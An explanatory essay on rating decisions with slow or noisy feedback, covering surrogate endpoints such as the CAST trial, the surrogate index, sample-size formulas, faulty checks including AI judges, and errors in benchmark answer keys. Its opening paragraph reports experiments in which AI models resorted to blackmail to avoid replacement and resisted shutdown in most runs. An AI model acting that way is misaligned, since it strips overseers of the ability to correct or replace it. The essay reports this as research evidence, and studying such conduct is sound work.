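Tests of different models suggest that both can happen. Catalini and colleagues describe an experiment in a simulated company, where AI models learned that they were about to be replaced and could prevent it only through blackmail. Five models from five developers attempted blackmail in roughly 80% or more of runs. In other tests, where models were told to allow themselves to be shut down, Grok 4 resisted in about 72–97% of runs, while Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. These experiments compared rival models rather than a model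 and its successor, so they are only indirect evidence. Still, the team can test a new model for the old one's known failures before relying on it. The old model's good record is less informative, because the new model may fail in ways that the old one never did.

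## Using early indicators in place of slow outcomes

An AI model that is retired after 22 months can't learn from an outcome that takes three years, and a patient with advanced cancer may not be able to wait that long. In such cases people often judge a decision by a *surrogate*, an earlier measurement that stands in for the outcome, such as whether a drug shrinks tumours. A surrogate can shorten the feedback delay from years to weeks, but it is misleading when a decision improves the surrogate without improving the outcome.

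### What a surrogate must do

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for surrogates, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use as their starting point. Once we know a patient's result on the surrogate, learning which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome. In symbols,

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S),

where Y is the outcome, S the surrogate and W the treatment. If a drug prolongs life only by shrinking tumours, then two similar patients whose tumours shrank equally should have the same chance of survival, even if only one of them took the drug.

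A surrogate must do more than predict the outcome. Suppose that heart patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die than those with few, and that a drug suppresses irregular heartbeats but is also slightly toxic. The table shows 1,000 patients without the drug and 1,000 with it.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with frequent irregular heartbeats | 500 | 100 |
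| Deaths among them | 50 (10%) | 14 (14%) |
| Patients with few irregular heartbeats | 500 | 900 |
| Deaths among them | 20 (4%) | 72 (8%) |
| All deaths | 70 | 86 |

The drug cuts the number of patients with frequent irregular heartbeats from 500 to 100. Someone who knew only this and the death rates without the drug would expect 46 deaths among the treated patients (10% of 100 plus 4% of 900), down from 70 without it. But the drug's toxicity adds four percentage points to every patient's risk of death, which causes 40 more deaths, for a total of 86. Prentice's criterion fails here because the drug still affects the risk of death among patients with the same surrogate result. Among patients with few irregular heartbeats, 8% of those on the drug die, compared with 4% of those not on it.

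Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

A surrogate can also mislead when a hidden cause affects both it and the long-term outcome. For example, people with a lot of free time use a website more this week and are more likely to be using it next year. A new feature may increase everyone's use this week, but it won't give them more free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such a cause can make surrogates overstate long-term benefits, even if the whole effect of the treatment passes through them.

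### The CAST trial

The heart example is a simplified version of a real case. Doctors knew that irregular heartbeats were associated with death from heart disease, and regulators had approved drugs that suppressed these heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths. It began enrolling patients at 27 clinical centres in June 1987.

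Patients in the CAST trial had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature heartbeats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Doctors first gave them the drugs openly to find one that suppressed their irregular heartbeats. They randomised only patients whose irregular heartbeats fell by 80–90% on at least one drug, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*. A drug had therefore already improved the early indicator in every patient in the comparison, including those later given a placebo.

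Of these patients, 432 received encainide, 323 received flecainide and 743 received a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). At the placebo group's death rate, about 26 of the treated patients would have died, so the drugs were associated with roughly 37 extra deaths. Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to suppress, caused two-thirds of the deaths in the trial.

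The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. They kept testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped it too because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

Tracking more symptoms would probably not have revealed the danger. The trial's report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), found that fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and other non-fatal events were about equally common with and without the drugs. The investigators also couldn't explain how the drugs had killed people. A reviewer who rejected a surrogate only when she could think of a specific way for it to fail might well have accepted this one.

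*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later made a different mistake with CAST by applying its result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had never studied. Evidence that a surrogate fails can be as hard to apply to new cases as evidence that it works.

### Approving cancer drugs early

Regulators rely heavily on two surrogates for survival in cancer trials. The *response rate* is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. *Progression-free survival* is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Since 1992 the FDA has granted *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious diseases when a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial, after which the approval can become a regular one or be withdrawn.

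*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* follows 167 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 (61%) to regular approval, manufacturers or the FDA had withdrawn 31 (19%), and 34 (20%) were still pending. The median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

A drug's conversion to regular approval doesn't show that it extends life, because the confirmatory trial may rely on a surrogate too. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), describes a study of 48 conversions. The FDA based 40% of them on overall survival, 44% on progression-free survival and most of the rest on tumour response. AACR (2024) reports that the FDA converted 63% of 46 approvals granted between 2013 and 2017 that had more than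 five years of follow-up, although only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. Counting every conversion as proof that the original surrogate was right would sometimes mean checking one surrogate against another.

A better test is whether drugs with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on survival. Measuring this *trial-level* association takes many trials. An individual-level association, in which patients whose tumours shrink live longer, is easier to find but can arise because healthier patients do better on both measures. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) reviews the evidence for colorectal cancer using R², the share of the variation in survival effects that the effects on a surrogate explain. In cancer that had spread, the median R² was 0.33 for response rate and 0.55 for progression-free survival. In stage II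 and III colon cancer, it was 0.92 for disease-free survival, the time patients remain free of cancer after treatment. A regulator can therefore have a good surrogate for one stage of a disease and a poor one for another.

Defenders of early approval reply that waiting for survival data also causes deaths. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much life early access added for older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. It covers 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 patients received the drugs early and gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, or about five months each on average.

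The gains behind this average were very uneven. Only 45% of these patients received a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and three approvals produced 68% of the life-years. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per life-year. The estimated benefit may also be somewhat too high, because when a prescription could have been for several uses, Naci and colleagues assigned it to the one with a survival benefit.

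An early indicator, or surrogate, can be worth using even if it is wrong more often than right. Suppose 10,000 patients a year would take a new drug, and a survival trial takes three years. Given a favorable surrogate result, there is a 40% chance that the drug extends life by half a year per patient and a 60% chance that it shortens life by a tenth of a year. Approving the drug before the trial would let 30,000 more patients take it, for an average gain of 30,000 × (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1) = 4,200 life-years. If a bad drug would instead shorten life by 0.4 years, early approval would lose 1,200 life-years on average. The regulator therefore has to estimate how much harm is done when the surrogate is wrong, as well as how often it is wrong.

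The regulator can also limit the harm by treating the approval as provisional. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial drugs tended to get regular approval soonest, so a late confirmatory trial is a reason for caution. However, RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that the share of cancer drug approvals supported by studies with no comparison group rose from 12.9% in 2006–2010 to 37.2% in 2021–2025. Such studies can show that tumours shrank, but not how long the same patients would have lived on another treatment.

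### Combining surrogates into an index

A single surrogate often captures only part of an effect. Smaller classes might raise children's later earnings by improving their mathematics, reading and social skills, so mathematics scores alone would miss much of the effect. The *surrogate index* of Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang combines several early measurements into a prediction of the later outcome.

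It uses two sets of data. In the first, an experiment, researchers know who received the treatment and how the surrogates turned out, but not the final outcome. In the second, often older records, they know the surrogates and the final outcome but don't need to know who was treated. They use the second set to predict the outcome from the surrogates,

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

where X stands for characteristics that people had before the treatment, such as age. They then calculate this prediction for everyone in the experiment and compare the averages. In a randomised experiment,

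estimated effect = average h in the treatment group − average h in the control group.

Suppose that in older school records each extra point in mathematics goes with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a rise of 0.3 percentage points. If small classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

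For this to equal the true effect, the treatment and control groups must be similar at the start, which randomisation ensures. The surrogates must also meet Prentice's criterion, an assumption called *surrogacy*, and must predict the outcome in the same way in both sets of data, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. In their example, an online shop's old records show that people who click on informative advertisements often buy the product. If the shop switches to clickbait, clicks will go up but will lead to purchases less often. Adding time spent on the site as a second surrogate would help, since people who click by mistake tend to leave quickly.

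Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The researchers set the later results aside and tried to estimate this effect from the early ones. They used records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt predicted the nine-year average. The table compares their estimates with a naive one that assumes the average effect so far will last.

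| Quarters of data used | Naive estimate | Surrogate index | Standard error of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came close to the nine-year result, while the naive estimate was almost double that result because the programme's effect faded. The index was also close for earnings, estimating a gain of $239 per quarter from six quarters of data, compared with $249 in the full trial. This is encouraging because Riverside pushed people to take any job quickly, while the other sites put more emphasis on training.

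But the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had all nine years of results. Someone who stopped after one quarter would have reported 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, and been confident in a figure that was far too low. The standard error accounts for sampling variation but not for effects that the surrogates miss.

Athey and colleagues also used the full data to test the assumptions. After one quarter, surrogacy clearly failed, because people in the programme later worked 5.2 points more than people in the control group with the same early record. After six quarters this gap was only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Comparability failed even then, as people in Riverside later worked about 1.1 points less than similar people elsewhere. The estimate still held because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when we subtract the control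 group from the treatment group. A gap that was larger for people with better early results would cause bias.

Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data are consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Without the comparability assumption, the range is from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise. The precise answer therefore comes largely from the assumptions, so a rater should ask what evidence supports them.

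### How well surrogates have worked elsewhere

Online companies can test surrogates more often than anyone else because they run thousands of randomised experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 200 experiments on Netflix's recommendation algorithms, with 1,098 test groups. It predicted each change's average effect over 63 days from the first 14 days of data on the same measure. The prediction and the full result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

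The reported 95% agreement overstates how useful the surrogate is, because a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have matched about 79% of the 63-day results without using any data. The 95% also looks slightly too high. The surrogate found no significant effect in 86.5% of cases, compared with about 79% at 63 days, so the two sets of results can agree at most 92.5% of the time.

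The figures for launches are more useful. Of the changes selected using the surrogate, 79% also had a significant benefit at 63 days, and none was significantly harmful in the full data. The surrogate identified 65% of all the changes with a significant benefit. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed improvements, while two-week tests could free enough capacity for up to 300% more. A company can accept missing some improvements because it can try again next month, but a patient who misses an effective cancer drug usually doesn't get another chance.

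This was also a fairly easy test. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the surrogate is partly a measurement of the outcome itself. Two months is also short compared with most delays that make surrogates necessary. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) covered a longer period and found that after the first month the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did no better than the existing policy.

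*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Most thought that an early effect rarely changes sign later, and that an early measurement of the outcome itself is often hard to beat as a surrogate. They also said that there was little systematic public evidence for this, since companies seldom run long experiments.

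The exceptions they describe tend to involve quality, and in two of them the early result would have led a company to the wrong decision. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the rules that limited the spread of clickbait and similar content. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

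*Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data*, by Bernard, Lee and Wang, compared the index with the actual results of nine long-running randomised trials in development economics. A summary of the work, *Estimating long term treatment effects*, reports that the index underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because the researchers lacked some of the relevant surrogates. Its estimates were more precise, however, with standard errors about half the size of those from the real long-term results. The bias seemed smaller for simpler programmes, but it didn't depend on how well the surrogates predicted outcomes in the older records. This suggests that predictive accuracy alone isn't enough to validate a surrogate.

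### Rating a surrogate

A rater should start with past trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and check whether trials with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. The colorectal framework awards up to 8 points for this trial-level association and only 2 for the association across individual patients. It awards up to 4 more for the number of trials.

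Two problems can make this evidence look better than it is. Companies usually end experiments early when the first results are very bad, so the record contains few tests of whether an early harm lasts. Chance can also produce a false association. If the treatment group happens to include unusually healthy people, both its surrogate and its outcome will look good even if the treatment does nothing. Sigerson and colleagues recommend splitting each experiment at random, then comparing the treatment's effect on the surrogate in one half with its effect on the outcome in the other. The true effect is the same in both halves, but chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other.

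The rater can then calculate how much of the effect the surrogate captures:

share captured = effect predicted from the surrogate ÷ actual effect on the outcome.

In the GAIN trial, the share was 3.3/6.4, or 52%, after two quarters and 95% after six. The share needs a margin of error because the actual effect is uncertain too. The trial's 95% interval for that effect runs from about 4.0 to 8.8 points, so the share after six quarters could be anywhere from about 70% to 150%, before allowing for error in the index. If the predicted and actual effects have opposite signs, as in the heart example, the rater should record a reversal instead of a share.

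The range of interventions matters as much as the number of trials. Experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that a surrogate works well only among similar experiments, and that a surrogate learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to a ranking algorithm. Even within one type of change, old evidence can go out of date, especially once people start designing changes to move the surrogate. A surrogate may also work for some users or patients and not others. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes scoring a surrogate's reliability and looking for the groups in which it fails.

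If several surrogates are available, the rater can compare the decisions they would have led to. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix did this with 123 past experiments, chosen because they resembled the ones it planned to run. Netflix estimated how much each launch rule would have improved the long-term measure, and adopted a new surrogate as a result.

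For a new kind of decision, the rater has to discount the surrogate, and she can estimate by how much from past failures to transfer. Suppose she has trials of five classes of cancer drug. For each class, she uses the other four to predict its effect on survival. The predictions miss by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 months, so the typical miss (the square root of the average squared miss) is about 3 months.

If the surrogate predicts that a drug of a sixth class will add 4 months of life, and misses are equally likely in either direction and roughly follow a bell curve, there is about a 91% chance that the drug extends life at all. The same prediction would be almost conclusive for another drug from a familiar class, where the typical miss might be 1 month. If the first five classes all did worse than predicted, the average shortfall of 2.6 months should also be subtracted, which leaves an expected gain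 of 1.4 months. Five classes are too few to give a reliable margin of error, and the sixth may differ from them more than they differ from each other.

If she has only one class of past interventions, she can't calculate a discount this way, but she can calculate how large an unseen effect would have to be to reverse the conclusion. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this kind of analysis. In the heart example, the surrogate predicted 24 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, so a toxic effect that raised the death rate by 2.4 percentage points would have cancelled the benefit. If she can't rule out an effect of that size, she should treat the surrogate as a reason to run the longer trial, and rate the decision by how long that trial will take.

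## Counting how many decisions a noisy check needs

A noisier trial needs more patients, which can make it take longer. Similarly, checking a decider's record takes more decisions when the results are noisy. If an AI agent's last 20 code changes all worked, it may be excellent or just lucky, since an agent that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right. A rater can express noise as the number of checked decisions needed to tell a good decider from a slightly worse one.

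### Telling two deciders apart

The formula comes from medical trials, where researchers compare success rates under two treatments. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a version that works equally well for two deciders:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of decisions needed from each decider, p₁ and p₂ are their true success rates, and p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of declaring a difference when the deciders are equally good. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the gap if it is real.

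For success rates of 95% and 90%, the two terms in the square brackets are 0.73 and 0.31. The square of their sum is about 1.085, and dividing by 0.05² gives about 430 decisions for each rate.

| True success rates | Decisions needed from each decider |
|---|---|
| 95% and 80% | About 75 |
| 95% and 90% | About 430 |
| 95% and 92.5% | About 1,470 |
| 60% and 55% | About 1,530 |

The last row has the same five-point gap as the second but needs over three times as many decisions, because outcomes vary most when the success rate is near 50%. Hickey and colleagues note that halving the gap quadruples the required sample. The increase from the second row to the third is slightly less than fourfold because outcomes vary less as success rates approach 100%.

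The rater can estimate how long a check will take by dividing the number of decisions it needs by the number made per year, then adding the feedback delay. If the check needs 430 decisions, a team that merges 50 changes a week will have enough after about nine weeks. A hospital that does 100 kidney transplants a year needs more than four years, plus the follow-up of its last patients. A funder that starts three ten-year programmes a decade would need over 1,400 years.

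Giving both deciders the same cases can reduce the number needed, because then only the cases where one is right and the other is wrong help tell them apart. If only the better decider were right in 6% of cases and only the worse one in 1%, about 220 shared cases would be enough to detect the five-point gap.

It also helps to measure how well each decision turned out instead of recording only success or failure. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* (Bhandari, Petrisor and Schemitsch, 2007) describes a review of small surgical trials in which 37% of those that measured something like healing time had at least 80% power, compared with 19% of those that recorded a yes or no. The two groups of trials were about the same size.

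A comparison of too few decisions can make two deciders look equally good when they aren't. With 50 decisions each, it would detect a gap between 95% and 90% only about 15% of the time. Bhandari and colleagues cite a review of 117 orthopaedic trials with no significant difference, over 90% of which were too small to support a firm conclusion.

The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent and that both deciders face equally hard cases. If one faulty library breaks 40 code changes, the team has learned about only one mistake. If one judge sees easier defendants, analysts can reweight the records to make the cases comparable, but the result is then only as precise as one from a smaller, unweighted sample.

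### The fund manager

A fund manager produces a return every day, but it can take decades to establish that she has any skill. The *information ratio*, a common measure of a manager's performance, is her average yearly return above a benchmark, such as the market, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. If she beats the market by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4%, her ratio is 0.5.

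The t-statistic is the average excess return divided by its standard error, and after T years it should be about

t = information ratio × √T.

Researchers often ask for a t-statistic of 2, which a manager without skill reaches about 2% of the time. A manager with a ratio of 0.5 needs (2/0.5)² = 16 years to reach it. Price Action Lab's *Track Record Length For Determining Fund Manager Skill* discusses an example from the finance professor Kenneth French, in which a manager earns an extra 5% a year with volatility of 20%. That manager's ratio is 0.25, so reaching a t-statistic of 2 takes 64 years.

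A manager whose true ratio is 0.5 has only an even chance of reaching 2 after 16 years. For an 80% chance, the trustees would need about 32 years. Using monthly returns gives them 12 times as many numbers, but each is so much noisier relative to the average gain that the wait stays the same.

After three years, a manager with a ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-statistic of only 0.87. A manager with no skill does at least that well 19% of the time, and the manager with a ratio of 0.5 trails the market just as often. French says in CIO's *Are You Lucky or Skilled?* that the signal-to-noise ratio in three years of returns is "about zero". Swedroe reports in *Sorting Luck From Skill* that research attributes about 92% of the variation in performance between funds to random noise.

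Picking a manager for her record makes the problem worse. Among 1,000 managers with no skill, about 23 would reach a t-statistic of 2 by luck, and those are the ones trustees hear about. Three years of returns should therefore count for little in the decision to keep a manager. Her fees should probably count for more, since the trustees can look them up and know they will reduce every future return.

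### When the record has no errors

Some deciders have made no known errors, so there is no error rate to compare. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the *rule of three* for surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. If n cases (more than about 30) include no errors, the error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. If 300 checks include no errors, for example, the rate is below about 1%.

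The 3 comes from finding the error rate p that would produce n decisions without a mistake only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. For example, a decider with a 1% error rate would make 300 decisions without a mistake about 4.9% of the time. If the checks find one error, it takes about 470 of them instead of 300 to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

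An error rate below 1% may be good enough when a mistake wastes an hour of work, but it is little reassurance when a mistake is a disaster. At that rate, a system that makes 100,000 decisions a year could have almost 1,000 disasters. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million decisions without an error.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

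Aircraft software has to meet an even stricter standard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing a single copy until it failed once would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

A check can also find no errors because nobody looked hard enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a check catches 80% of errors, finding none in 300 decisions only puts the error rate below 1.25%. If all 300 decisions came from calm years, even a perfect check can't show how the decider would handle a financial crisis.

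One objection to these calculations is that they ignore what we already know about the decider. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that nobody would build a car without other grounds for confidence in it, so we should ask how much the clean miles add to those grounds. For example, if earlier evidence is equivalent to 2,700 clean decisions, another 300 bring the limit down to about 0.1%. The objection is fair, but someone has to show that the earlier evidence applies to the new conditions. The contributor also says that people still claim great safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

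Treating the upper limit as an estimate can also lead to bad choices. If a new drug has harmed none of 100 patients and an old one has harmed 100 of 10,000, the upper limit is 3% for the new drug and about 1.2% for the old one. A regulator who compared only these limits would prefer the old drug, even with good laboratory evidence that the new one is safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire and recommends using all the available information.

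### Correcting for a faulty check

So far we have mostly assumed that the check is always right. If a check makes mistakes, the share of decisions it flags can be quite different from the share that are wrong. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain. It uses the check's *sensitivity*, the share of errors it catches, and its *specificity*, the share of sound decisions it passes:

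true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a check flags 10% of decisions, catches 80% of errors and passes 95% of sound decisions. The true error rate is then (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7%. Among 1,000 decisions, about 67 are errors, and the check catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 sound decisions, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms.

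Such a check also increases the number of decisions the rater needs. If two deciders have error rates of 5% and 10%, it will flag 8.75% of one's decisions and 12.5% of the other's. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.75, so the rater needs about 1,060 decisions from each decider instead of about 430.

The correction depends on accurate figures for sensitivity and specificity. If the 95% specificity came from testing the check on 100 sound decisions, the true value could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The corrected error rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 11%.

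Edwards and colleagues give an example from a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance arises because an earlier study measured the test's specificity on only 32 uninfected women.

Researchers now use the same correction for AI systems that grade other AI systems, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. The correction sometimes gives impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity figure rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that set were below zero. No formula can recover errors when a check flags nothing, as happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where an AI judge missed all 23 defects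 that people confirmed in one batch.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the check is barely better than chance. If a check catches 55% of errors and passes 50% of sound decisions, the correction divides by 0.05, so a one-point change in the share flagged changes the corrected estimate by 20 points. A rater should also measure sensitivity and specificity on the kind of decision being rated.

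### Errors in the answer key

Measuring a check's sensitivity and specificity requires a ground truth, which can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used to compare their models. A solution counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers independently reviewing each one.

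In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required a specific function name that the description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

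The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. But about 82 of them are flawed, so at least 16% of the 500 are. If a model that hadn't seen the answers could pass none of those 82, it could score at most about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

These flaws can also give the wrong model a higher score. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning referred to release notes containing the missing detail. NeuronFeed, a news site, reports that OpenAI later found flaws that broke about 30% of 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the set OpenAI had recommended as a replacement.

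Mathematics problems with definite answers can have the same trouble. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A faulty answer key may therefore still show which decider is better, even when it is too inaccurate to estimate how often either one is right.

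Auditors should re-examine some decisions that passed. If they check only failures, as OpenAI mostly did, they will find right answers that the key rejects but may never find wrong answers that it accepts.

### Noise audits

Many decisions have no answer key, and the check is one person's judgement. An organisation can still measure the noise by having several people judge the same cases independently and comparing their answers. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a *noise audit* in their book *Noise* (2021). They describe one at an insurance company, where executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% when pricing the same case, but the median difference was 55%. If two quotes average $10,000, a 55% difference means one is $7,250 and the other $12,750.

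The book also discusses a study in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the defendants in 16 invented cases. The average prison sentence was 7 years, and two judges picked at random differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. About half of the variance arose because some judges were harsher than others overall, and the rest because judges reacted differently to particular cases. A court could adjust for a judge who is always harsh, but differences in how judges react to particular cases are much harder to correct without asking more judges.

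Because a noise audit needs no ground truth, a funder can run one on research proposals years before any results arrive. The audit measures only how much reviewers differ, so it will miss a mistake they all make, such as overrating fashionable topics. Some of those differences may reflect disagreement over values, which is not noise.

### Averaging several checkers

If reviewers' errors are independent, averaging their scores makes some of the errors cancel out. If the errors are partly shared, the gain is smaller. When each reviewer's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of k reviewers has an error of

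σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

The table applies this to reviewers who score research proposals out of 100, each with a typical error of 10 points.

| Number of reviewers | Error if independent | Error if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

If the correlation between reviewers is 0.3, a hundred reviewers provide only about as much information as three independent ones. Most of the benefit comes from the first few, so a funder with money for a hundred reviews would usually do better to assign four reviewers to each of 25 proposals.

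Voting works in a similar way for yes-or-no verdicts. If three independent checkers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than any one of them, at 35%. If the 80% checkers all get the same 10% of cases wrong but make their other errors independently, the majority of three is right about 87% of the time, and adding more checkers can't raise that above 90%.

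Engineers have tried to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can assume these versions fail independently, and that testing can't establish it at the very low failure rates aircraft need. Independence is even harder to assume for copies of one AI model, which can all make the same mistake, as the Gemini agents did on the sanctions question. Reviewers who discuss a case before scoring it may also share errors, which is a good reason to collect their scores first.

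A team can plant faults to measure how often two checkers miss the same ones. Suppose each checker misses 20 of 100 faults. If their misses are independent, about 4 faults should get past both. If 12 do, the second checker has caught only 8 of the 20 that the first missed. The team would then probably gain more from a different kind of check, such as automated tests alongside a human reader, than from a third checker like the first two.

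## Estimating outcomes of the options not taken

More checkers can make a verdict on a decision more reliable, but when a judge jails a defendant until trial, they can't observe what he would have done if released. If she releases him and he disappears, the court finds out. Her record can therefore show her mistaken releases but not her mistaken detentions, and rating her on it would give her a reason to jail more people.

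Let Y₁ be what happens to a person under one option and Y₀ what happens to the same person under the other. The effect of choosing the first option is Y₁ − Y₀, but nobody can observe both outcomes. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. The effect also depends on the alternative, so a reviewer has to name the alternative before estimating the effect. For example, jail may look better when compared with release on a promise than when compared with release under supervision.

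Holland described two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that two situations are alike enough for one to stand in for the other. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, and a software team makes a similar assumption when it compares two versions of a program. The second is to estimate the average effect over many people instead of the effect on one person. An average could show that a court jails too many defendants, but not whether it should have jailed a particular man.

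Average outcomes are easy to estimate when the people who got each option are alike, but judges try to release the safer defendants and jail the riskier ones. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because past decisions determine which outcomes, or labels, are recorded. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive well beyond criminal justice. For instance, a bank learns whether people repay loans only if it lends to them.

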